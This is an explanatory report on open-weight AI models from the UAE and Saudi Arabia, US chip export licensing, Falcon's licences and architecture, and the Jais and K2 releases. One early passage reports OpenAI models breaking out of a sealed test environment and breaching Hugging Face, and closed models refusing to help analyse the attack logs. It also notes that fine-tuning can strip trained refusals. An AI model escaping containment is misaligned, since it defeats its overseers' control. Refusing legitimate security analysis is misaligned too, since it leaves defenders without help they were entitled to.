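# Open AI models from the Gulf states, American chip controls and rules on releasing model weights

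## Open weights, chip exports and the Gulf's AI institutions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fund large AI models and let anyone download some of them. They train and run those models mostly on chips designed by American companies, and the US government decides who abroad may buy such chips. Many countries depend on American chips, and Chinese, French and American developers also give models away, but the combination is more unusual. A state that publishes a model permanently gives up control of it, and the conditions it accepts when buying chips under another country's export law could in principle extend to what it publishes.

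### What a developer publishes

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which are set by training. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. The finished numbers are the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, similarly defines weights as what a model has learned, which is combined with an architecture to turn inputs into outputs. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers combine, and developers often describe it in public. The money spent on training goes into producing the weights. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough hardware can use the model.

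Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling this kind of access, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Keeping the weights lets the company watch for misuse, fix the model quickly, refuse requests, or cut off a customer or a whole country.

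In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the sealed environment in which they were being tested and breached the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. A government that rents all its AI from abroad runs the same risk of being refused, with more at stake.

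A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind them. (The Open Source Initiative uses the term more narrowly, for models released without the data and code.) To make a model open source under the Initiative's definition, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe it. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission.

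A model can miss the standard because its developer withholds the code or the description of the data, or because the developer publishes everything but under a licence that forbids some uses. Such a model licence sets the developer's terms for users and is unrelated to the export licences that governments issue. Gulf developers have released models with varying degrees of openness, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models alone have come out under more than one licence.

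The difference between open weights and open source matters most to people who want to check or rebuild a model. With only the weights, they can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, but they cannot reproduce it or find out what went into it. The Open Source Initiative calls the changes that weights alone permit "superficial fine-tuning". That understates their importance for safety, because fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. Even the chipmaker Nvidia, which campaigns for open models, concedes that people try to weaken the models' safeguards.

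A developer cannot undo the release of model weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep and copy them. The developer can take down the web page, tighten the licence on the next version or sue someone who breaks the terms, but none of this deletes the copies other people hold. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it, and someone who liked the flaw will keep the old one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rests much of the case against releasing the most capable models on this point. The point holds regardless of who makes it, though Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the argument, as Nvidia has in the opposite one.

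A limit on open weights therefore has to take effect before the developer uploads the file. A release rule is any law, treaty term, licence condition or voluntary commitment that restricts when a developer may publish weights. A government could attach such a licence condition to a sale of chips, which makes the Gulf's position delicate.

### Chips and the permission to buy them

A developer can produce a national model cheaply by fine-tuning someone else's open weights on local text and renaming the result. A state that wants to train its own model from scratch needs advanced chips because training takes so much computation.

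Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about what a good Nvidia chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need about 475 years. Two thousand of them working together would need about three months if nothing went wrong. Experiments, failed runs and answering users once the model is finished all require additional computation.

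Gulf plans require far more than two thousand chips. Builders measure AI data centres by the electrical power they draw, and Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 advanced chips. HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, plans 3 gigawatts by 2030, or about 1.5 million chips at that rate. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives a lower ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, which would reduce the total to about a million. By either estimate, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for HUMAIN in November 2025 were a few per cent of the number it would need.

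Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that can do this work at scale. The chips are made mainly in Taiwan, but American law still covers them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, apply to American items anywhere in the world and to many items that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Ordering through a dealer in a third country does not avoid the rules, because shipping a controlled chip onward needs the same permission as shipping it from the United States. Buyers could turn to Chinese chips, but Washington distrusts companies that use Chinese equipment. G42, the Abu Dhabi group that buys most of the UAE's American chips, removed Huawei hardware from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, according to TNW's *G42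 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

An export licence is the US government's permission for a particular export to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues it, normally to the seller. Whether the seller needs one depends on the item, its destination country, who will use it and for what. BIS can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Conditions let BIS influence the buyer even after delivery, because a buyer who breaks them risks losing the next shipment.

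Commerce made its November 2025 approvals for G42 and HUMAIN contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. Two months later, Soliman was still urging the department to publish them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether any of the requirements applied to the models that the buyers would train or release.

Washington can also withhold chips by delaying approvals. President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 amid announcements of very large deals, and HUMAIN spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. The first approvals came six months later. Just Security found that by early July 2026 only a first batch, of unstated size, had reached G42. Later that month a new American rule moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries and lifted most of the licensing burden there. It did not add Saudi Arabia to the group. Even G42 can buy chips without a licence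 only until about April 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW.

### Who owns the Gulf's AI developers

Every body that matters here belongs to a government or stands very close to one, though the legal forms differ.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is a government research centre in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, so a decision to publish Falcon's weights is made within the state. TII's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global center for advanced technology research* (2020) describes it as the applied research "pillar" of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the emirate's body for research policy and funding, and announced seven research centres within TII. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* still called TII the council's applied research arm in January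 2026.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which makes the K2 models, is also a public institution. The Abu Dhabi government founded it in 2019 and named it after the man who is now the UAE's president. But as a university, it has academic reasons to publish.

G42 is harder to classify. It is a private company, founded in 2018 and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. Just Security calls G42 "state-run" but also refers to its "royal owner", and the two descriptions are hard to separate when the chairman is both a royal and a senior official. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists among G42's board members the head of Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and Jassem Al Zaabi, identified as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance in an earlier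 notice from the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

The same board includes the Americans Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which is a minority shareholder, and Egon Durban, co-chief executive of Silver Lake. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American owners so that it could keep buying chips. A sale would make the UAE's main AI company American, at least formally. G42 declined to comment, and TNW, which relayed the report, had not verified it.

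Core42, G42's cloud and computing subsidiary, runs much of the hardware. G42 formed it in October 2023 by merging three of its units.

Among the Gulf's AI institutions, MGX is the investor and does not make models. UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council as its creator and Mubadala and G42 as its founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and the council, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. People familiar with the plan said in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia that the Abu Dhabi government would provide the first money and that they expected MGX to manage more than $100 billion within a few years. Some of its money goes to foreign developers and their data centres, including a site near Paris whose main tenant is Mistral, a French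 company that publishes open weights.

Saudi Arabia has fewer AI institutions, and they are easier to tell apart. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, started ALLaM, the kingdom's family of Arabic language models. HUMAIN has since taken over ALLaM. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, initially owned all of HUMAIN. PIF announced the launch in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), published in the week of President Trump's visit to the kingdom.

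The oil company Aramco closed its purchase of 49 per cent of HUMAIN on 1 November 2026, leaving PIF with 51 per cent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. The Saudi state holds the great majority of Aramco's shares, so HUMAIN remains mostly state-owned, now through two shareholders instead of one.

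Qatar has an Arabic model as well, Fanar, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha developed.

### Two aims and one supplier

Gulf governments want AI to raise their international standing. One Saudi-based executive quoted by Just Security hoped the region would become the "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China. Releasing a model that researchers abroad download and build on is a fairly cheap way for a small state to get noticed, and much cheaper than winning customers from OpenAI.

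Gulf states also want independence, and a home-made model gives them part of it. No foreign company can switch off a model that runs on a ministry's own machines. The chips in those machines will keep working, but they age quickly, and a Gulf state still depends on Washington for the new chips it needs to build its next model.

If the United States sold chips only to buyers who agreed not to publish the weights of their strongest models, Gulf developers would have to choose between getting the chips and continuing the open releases that have earned them attention. A Gulf government might also limit releases without being asked, to show Washington that it can be trusted with the hardware, but it would lose standing as a result.

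American pressure of this kind is far from certain, because American opinion on open weights is divided. The White House adviser David Sacks has publicly championed them, while other officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models and giving away the result. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people build models, founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to lobby for open models. G42, the Gulf's largest buyer of American chips, joined Nvidia, its main supplier, in the alliance. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) opens with a statement from G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, that "Frontier open models are essential." The US government, which licenses the chip exports, has yet to settle on a position.

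## The Falcon models and the licences they were released under

TII has published model weights under the Falcon name since 2023. The largest Falcon model, with 180 billion parameters, came out in September of that year, and the largest since then has 34 billion. TII first asked for royalties on the models, then switched to a standard open-source licence, and now uses its own licence, which forbids certain uses.

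### Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B

TII started writing its training software in August 2022 and began training that December. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the three resulting models, which have 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Most of their training text came from RefinedWeb, TII's collection of about 5 trillion tokens of English web pages, which it had filtered for quality and stripped of duplicates. The Falcon team trained small models and found that well-filtered web text could beat curated collections of material such as books and scientific papers, which many developers at the time believed a good model also needed.

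TII trained Falcon 40B on 1 trillion tokens using 384 Nvidia A100 chips. It trained Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi's flagship model, on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 A100s rented from the American company Amazon through its cloud service.

Besides the weights, TII released 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the collection, and a long report on how it had trained the models. Almazrouei and colleagues complained that the leading developers disclosed very little at the time. They ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. They based this ranking mainly on tests of the raw models, before the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

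### The 2024 models

In May 2024 TII released Falcon 2 11B, which has about a sixteenth of Falcon 180B's parameters but was trained on more text. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists its training data as 5 trillion tokens. TII also made a version that accepts images.

Falcon Mamba 7B came later that year and was a bigger technical departure. It replaced attention, the mechanism at the core of nearly all large language models, with a state-space design whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. A year earlier, Almazrouei and colleagues had declined to try state-space models because such designs had mostly not been shown to work at scale.

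Falcon 3, released in December 2024, returned to an attention-based architecture. It came in four sizes, and TII stressed that they could run on a laptop. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients* puts the training data at 2 trillion tokens for the 10-billion-parameter version and only 100 billion for the 3-billion one. The second figure is too low for a competitive model trained from scratch, so it probably counts only the extra training TII did after cutting the model down from a larger one.

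### How the hybrid design of Falcon-H1 works

In May 2025 TII combined the two designs in Falcon-H1, a family of six models from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and the largest on about 18 trillion. The models handle 18 languages, including Arabic. TII published raw, instruction-tuned and compressed versions, with more than thirty available to download.

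The hybrid's gains are clearest in comparison with ordinary attention. When a model with attention reads a token, it computes three short lists of numbers for it: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to its representation of the current token. This lets the model retrieve an exact name or figure from hundreds of pages earlier. But the hundred-thousandth token needs about a hundred thousand comparisons, and reading *n* tokens takes roughly *n*²/2 in total, so an input twice as long takes about four times as many. The model also has to keep every key and value in memory for as long as the conversation lasts.

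A state-space layer keeps no such record. It holds a block of numbers of fixed size, the state, and updates it once per token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the incoming token, hₜ is the state after reading it, and yₜ is the layer's output. Aₜ controls how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ controls how much of the new token is added, and Cₜ controls what the layer reads out. In Mamba, the kind of state-space layer that TII uses, all three depend on the token, so the layer can retain an important word and gradually discard filler. Each token takes the same amount of computation however many came before it, so doubling the length of the input only doubles the computation. But the state has a fixed size, so it cannot preserve every detail of a long document.

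Every layer of Falcon-H1 runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side (a head is one of several small units that do the same job in parallel). Both kinds receive the same input, and the layer joins their outputs end to end. Other hybrids alternate between different kinds of layer. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) contrasts the small Falcon-H1 models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 layers of linear attention, which takes less computation, and 6 of ordinary attention.

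TII joined the outputs of the attention and state-space heads, rather than averaging them as some earlier designs did, which let it choose freely how much of each mechanism to include. Zuo and colleagues tested this on models of about 1.2 billion parameters. They divided each layer's capacity into eight parts and trained a model on 70 billion tokens for each of the 21 ways to share those parts among attention, state-space heads and the layer's ordinary processing block. The models worked best with one eighth for attention, the smallest share tested. The finished models keep a few attention heads for precision, while the state-space heads do most of the mixing of information between tokens.

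The 34-billion-parameter model's memory use can be calculated from the dimensions that Zuo and colleagues list. Each of its 72 layers stores keys and values for 4 attention heads, with 128 numbers apiece. At two bytes per number, that is 72 × 4 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes per token. At the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens, the keys and values fill nearly 39 gigabytes. The state takes up about 150 megabytes at the same precision, regardless of input length, which is as much as the keys and values of 1,024 tokens.

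The hybrid saves memory by using less attention, though for very long inputs attention still accounts for nearly all of this memory. A model that did the same work with twice as many stored heads would need 77 gigabytes before loading any weights, which is about the whole memory of a high-end chip from 2023. In use, the hybrid brings a moderate gain in speed. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 to 100 per cent more output per second from its 7-billion-parameter hybrid than from Qwen3-8B, an attention-only model of similar size, when the answers were long.

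### The 2026 releases

Long answers matter most for reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they reply. TII released one, Falcon-H1R 7B, in January 2026. Chaabane and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 on 3.1 million examples of worked reasoning and other answers, using 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Another AI model wrote the reasoning, and mixing reasoning from several models made the results worse. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

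The Falcon-H1 Arabic models came out in the same month, with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. According to TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), TII trained them further on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and other multilingual material, and increased the share of dialect text because earlier users had found dialect performance weak. The two larger models accept up to 256,000 tokens, eight times the limit of their predecessor, Falcon Arabic.

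TII added three specialised models in October 2026, according to *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Falcon-Emirati is a 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1 Arabic for the Emirati dialect. Falcon-ASR, which has 1.6 billion parameters, transcribes speech in Arabic and four European languages, and Falcon OCR Arabic reads text from images. TII's website also lists Falcon Perception, which answers questions about pictures, and two tiny reasoning models, the smaller of which has 90 million parameters.

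TII has released its Arabic models less openly than its others. When it launched Falcon Arabic alongside Falcon-H1 in May 2025, anyone could download Falcon-H1, but Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that Falcon Arabic was not available for download and might get a special licence. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM* reported that all Falcon models were open source, but the first report is more credible because it addresses Falcon Arabic specifically. The January 2026 announcement offers the Falcon-H1 Arabic models "for use" without stating whether that includes the weights, and Al Bayan mentions only TII's own chat website as a way to use Falcon-Emirati. TII has given no safety reason for treating its Arabic models differently. A commercial reason seems more likely, since a Gulf developer has the best chance of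 finding paying customers in Arabic.

### What each licence allows

By default, copyright law forbids copying someone else's work. A licence permits it under certain conditions, and a user who breaks them loses the permission and can be sued. TII has used licences in four different ways.

The first Falcon licence covered Falcon 40B and the smaller models that TII released up to May 2023, and it required commercial users to pay royalties. Its definition of "derivative works" was unusually broad, covering both modified copies of Falcon and any model trained on Falcon's outputs. If a company had trained an unrelated model on sample answers written by Falcon 40B, TII's terms would have applied to that model too. A thread about the licence on the Open Source Initiative's forum had a heading disputing that it was open source.

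TII waived the royalties on 31 May 2023, six days after the release date given by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In its announcement, *UAE's Falcon 40B, World's Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute*, TII gave "global demand" for access as the reason and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a widely used standard software licence. People may run, change, sell and host the model for any purpose, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. They may also use any TII patents that the released software needs. Apache 2.0 has no clause about outputs. Its grant is irrevocable, so TII can put later models under stricter terms but cannot withdraw Falcon 40B from people who follow the licence.

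Three months later, TII released Falcon 180B under a slightly more restrictive licence. The model is royalty-free, and companies can build it into products and charge for them. TII added restrictions on illegal or harmful use and a limit on hosting that depends on who controls the running copy. A cloud company may rent machines to a customer who runs a private copy of Falcon 180B on them. It needs a separate agreement with TII to run one copy itself and sell answers or fine-tuning to many customers at once. These hosting rules also apply to modified versions of the model.

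That limit is more restrictive than it seems. Almazrouei and colleagues report that Falcon 180B typically needs a server with eight A100 chips, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model runs on an Apple laptop. Few small companies or university groups could afford such a server. They would naturally have turned to shared hosting, paying per query, but that was the one service for which TII kept the right to refuse permission. A hosting company that wanted to offer it would have had to negotiate with TII, presumably over a fee.

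According to TII's website, downloads of Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3 are subject to TII's own terms and an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Falcon-H1 is also released under the TII Falcon licence. Zuo and colleagues call it a "permissive open-source license". "Permissive" is fair for most businesses, but a model with a ban on harmful uses is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

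### Whether TII could enforce them

Enforcement depends mainly on whether TII can see a breach, and on whether the person responsible has anything to lose.

The hosting limit is the easiest licence term to monitor and enforce. A company that sells access to Falcon 180B has to advertise it, so TII can find the offer with a web search. The seller also has a name, an address and a bank account, so a lawyer's letter would usually be enough to make it comply.

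Royalties would have been harder to collect. A company can run Falcon 40B on its own servers, in a product with another name, and nothing in the weights reports this use to TII. TII would have had to rely on the company's honesty or a tip from an employee. Large companies do tend to pay, because their lawyers check the licences of everything they install. For the same reason, they tend to avoid a model with awkward terms when a free one is available, which may be part of what TII meant by global demand.

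The clause on outputs was nearly unenforceable. Text generated by Falcon carries no mark, and once another developer has mixed it into a training set with billions of other sentences, TII would have little chance of proving where it came from. Developers routinely train on other models' outputs, as TII itself did with Falcon-H1R.

An acceptable-use policy is weakest against the people it is aimed at. If a fraud gang downloaded Falcon 3 and used it to write phishing messages, TII could not see this or switch the model off. Ending the gang's licence would change nothing, since people who are already committing fraud will not stop over a breach of copyright. TII could ask Hugging Face to take down a modified version built for a forbidden purpose, but even if Hugging Face agreed, existing copies would remain. The policy has more force against a company that uses Falcon in a way that is lawful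 but forbidden by the policy.

Courts have also not settled whether copyright covers model weights. Copyright protects things that people author, but a training program sets the numbers in a weight file. If copyright does not cover the weights, TII would have to treat the licence as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who got the file from a friend may not have agreed to anything.

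None of the four sets of terms limits who may get the weights, so none could stand in for a release rule.

### How the models rank, and how open they are

In May 2023 Falcon 40B ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard, passing Meta's LLaMA, until then the best-known downloadable model. The leaderboard ranked downloadable models by their average score on a set of standard tests and left out closed models such as GPT-4. Falcon 180B took first place among the raw models that September.

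That lead did not last. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score, and its *Falcon 2 11B* gives the model 110, compared with 167 for the best model on the list. Falcon 2 ranks 225th of 257 models, partly because newer models have overtaken it, but it was already 33rd of 61 on the day it came out. TII had announced that it beat Meta's Llama 3 8B and cited the Hugging Face leaderboard as independent proof. Epoch AI's table gives 116 to a Meta model dated 18 April 2024, the day Llama 3 came out. That model scored 69 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, against 58 per cent for Falcon 2. Developers who choose their own tests can often find one their model wins, and Falcon 2 was ahead by 78 to 76 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense about sentences.

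The figures for the 2026 models come from TII. Falcon-H1R 7B scores 88.1 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and 83.1 per cent on the 2025 problems. It scores 68.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Chaabane and colleagues also had it write 512 solutions to each problem in parallel, abandoned those in which it showed low confidence and took a vote among the rest. That raised the 2025 score to 96.7 per cent, or 29 problems out of 30. These are very good results for a model that fits on one ordinary graphics card. The models it was compared with, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, were open models from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 perform much better than those.

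TII has a stronger claim to lead in Arabic. It reports scores on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard's tests of about 62 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 Arabic, 71.7 per cent for the 7-billion version and about 75 per cent for the 34-billion version. The 7-billion model beats Qatar's Fanar-9B and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM-7B, and the 34-billion model beats Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has about twice as many parameters. TII ran the tests with different software from the leaderboard's and found that this usually changed scores by less than a point. The comparison with ALLaM was fair, because TII tested a newer version than the leaderboard had, which raised the Saudi model's score.

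Increasing model size helped less with dialect. On AraDice, a test of Arabic dialects and regional culture, the 34-billion-parameter model scores around 53 and the 7-billion-parameter model scores in the mid-50s. Dialects may need better data more than bigger models. Falcon-Emirati takes that approach, and TII built it from Emirati material and synthetic text based on dialect resources. According to Al Bayan, it scores 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of Emirati speech, idiom and poetry, ahead of all the open models in the comparison.

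OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, audits what TII had disclosed about the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 as of September 2025. The auditors found that the raw and instruction-tuned weights were freely available and that the model was thoroughly described and its hardware documented. They found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, and they marked the licence as "not an open license".

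The audit's finding on data is, if anything, too generous to Falcon-H1, because it credits the model with a data sample that belongs to an older one. The auditors quote TII's description of its 2023 models, which were trained mostly on RefinedWeb, and cite the extract that TII published then. RefinedWeb is in English and Falcon-H1 works in 18 languages, so Falcon-H1's training data must be quite different. TII was more open in 2023, when it published a large part of the data and released two of its three models under Apache 2.0.

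### Why TII moved to smaller models

Almazrouei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had built Falcon around scale because larger training runs had improved models more reliably than clever ideas had. But Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, says in TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* that "performance is not just about scale." He credits better data and the hybrid design with letting a 34-billion-parameter model beat models twice its size on Arabic tests.

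Hacid told Inc. Arabia that small models run on phones and other devices at the edge of a network, answer quickly, cost less to operate, and protect privacy because the data need not leave the building. Privacy is especially important to ministries, hospitals and banks. At two bytes per parameter, Falcon 180B takes up 360 gigabytes and Falcon-H1R about 15.

The 2023 report already contained part of the argument. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for more parameters or more training text. Extra parameters increase the computation needed for every future answer, while extra text adds computation only during training. TII has greatly increased the ratio of training tokens to parameters in its models.

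| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 25 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 2024 | 11 billion | 5 trillion | 455 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 2025 | 33.6 billion | about 18 trillion | about 540 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 2025 | 7.6 billion | about 12 trillion | about 1,600 |

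Epoch AI's scores suggest that the trade was a good one. Its table includes a TII model from 6 September 2023, which by its date is Falcon 180B, with a score of 112. Falcon 2, released eight months later and a sixteenth of the size, scored 110. Both models scored 54 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

A small model can store fewer facts than a large one. On MMLU, which largely tests knowledge, Falcon 180B scored 71 per cent and the smaller Falcon 2 scored 58. Searching documents may make up for this, but a small model that has to answer from memory will be wrong more often.

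Even if Hacid's reasons are all sincere, TII may also have been unable or unwilling to keep up as other developers scaled their models. Parameters multiplied by training tokens gives almost the same figure for the largest Falcon-H1 as for Falcon 180B. TII's biggest training run of 2025 was therefore about as large as its biggest of 2023, while the leading developers had greatly increased theirs. It is hard to tell from outside whether money, chips or choice held TII back. But TII did have to get its hardware under American export rules in those years, and a developer that cannot count on getting many more chips has a good reason to become expert at small models.

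Whatever the cause, the shift changes what TII gives away. Falcon 180B was, by TII's account, close to the best model in the world when it was released. TII's current models are useful and cheap to run, and some of them lead in Arabic, but other developers have already released the weights of far more capable models. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would have covered Falcon 180B in 2023, but probably nothing TII has released since.

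## Open models from Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42

Abu Dhabi's other open models come from MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university, and from Inception, a G42 company. Both work with Cerebras, an American chip maker. While TII turned to smaller models, MBZUAI built larger ones and published more about how it made them. Its biggest model, released in September 2026, has 375 billion parameters, about twice as many as Falcon 180B.

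### Jais and Jais 2

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of these models, a 13-billion-parameter system for Arabic and English. Researchers from Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras wrote the paper. *Jais 2* (2026) describes two successors, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that the same three organisations trained from scratch.

Good Arabic text is scarce, and the team wanted to use all 624 billion tokens it had. In small trial runs, two parts English to one part Arabic worked best. That ratio would have left some of the Arabic unused, so the team tried mixtures with more Arabic relative to English and settled on 28 per cent Arabic, 40 per cent general web text, 20 per cent mathematics, 10 per cent code and 2 per cent synthetic text. The Arabic includes 26 billion tokens of expert-reviewed religious writing, but only about 600 million tokens from a curated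 dialect collection. Later training added poetry, cookery and dream interpretation.

*Jais 2* reports leading results among the open models it tested on two Arabic benchmarks. TII also claims that Falcon-H1 Arabic leads in Arabic. Each developer chose which rival models to include in its own comparison.

Jais 2 is an open-weights model rather than an open-source one. The team released the weights under what it calls a commercially permissive licence, but did not document the data well enough for anyone to rebuild the model. For example, it compared three public collections of English web text and identified the best one only as "Corpus 3".

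The team trained Jais 2 on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, supercomputers that Cerebras built with G42. Each links 64 Cerebras computers, and each computer has a single processor the size of a dinner plate, made from a silicon wafer that other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. A separate memory store holds the model's weights and sends them to the computers one layer at a time. Each computer uses its share of the text to calculate how the weights should change, and the network adds up the changes and returns them to the store. No computer has to hold the whole model, so the engineers did not have to split it across chips, and 64 computers ran nearly 64 times as fast as one. The team used Nvidia chips only for a final round of reinforcement learning.

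Both Condor Galaxy machines are in California, so the Emirati partners could train a national Arabic model without importing the chips. But the US government could cut off access to a machine in California more easily than to one in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras hardware also runs the Jais 2 chat app.

### What full openness adds to the weights

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 models. The university founded the institute in May 2025, and it has teams in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *K2 Horizon*. The institute calls its standard "360-open", which means that a developer publishes the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) as well as the final weights. *K2-V2* (2025), the institute's report on a 70-billion-parameter model, contrasts this standard with releases that are only open-weight,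 and it includes Falcon among them.

The largest such release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters that came out on 3 September 2026. Combs (2026) covered the launch in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Apache 2.0 covers the models and all the data except one web collection, which has a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source.

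MBZUAI released the training data later than announced. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported its release on launch day, but Cornelißen found the data still missing the day after. By November, MBZUAI had published the data for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For the later phases, it offers programs that regenerate the data. Much of that data is generated by AI models, which seldom produce the same text twice, so an outsider running the programs would get similar but not identical data.

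Further training on a company's own documents tends to make a model forget other things. A company that has the original training data can limit this by mixing some of the old text back in.

A model may do well in a mathematics contest because the questions were in its training data. Outsiders can also check K2-V2 for this, by searching its training data for the questions. Someone who has only a model's weights can feed it the start of a question and see whether it continues word for word. MBZUAI ran this second test on questions from the 2025 AIME. K2-V2 reproduced 14 per cent of the sentences exactly, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B reproduced 23 per cent. The result is hard to interpret, because contest questions end in stock phrases that a model could guess.

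Checkpoints show when a model gained or lost an ability. K2-V2 finished pre-training unable to solve any of the 2025 AIME problems. MBZUAI then trained it on text that included much worked reasoning, and by the end it could solve over 80 per cent of them if allowed 64 attempts at each. MBZUAI also asked successive checkpoints to explain quantum entanglement to a five-year-old, a school student and a physics graduate, and had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers. A late checkpoint scored 0.85 out of 1. The checkpoint from the next stage, which concentrated on very long documents, scored 0.25 because it switched between teddy bears, socks and magic gloves without ever giving an answer. A developer who wants a general assistant can start from the earlier checkpoint.

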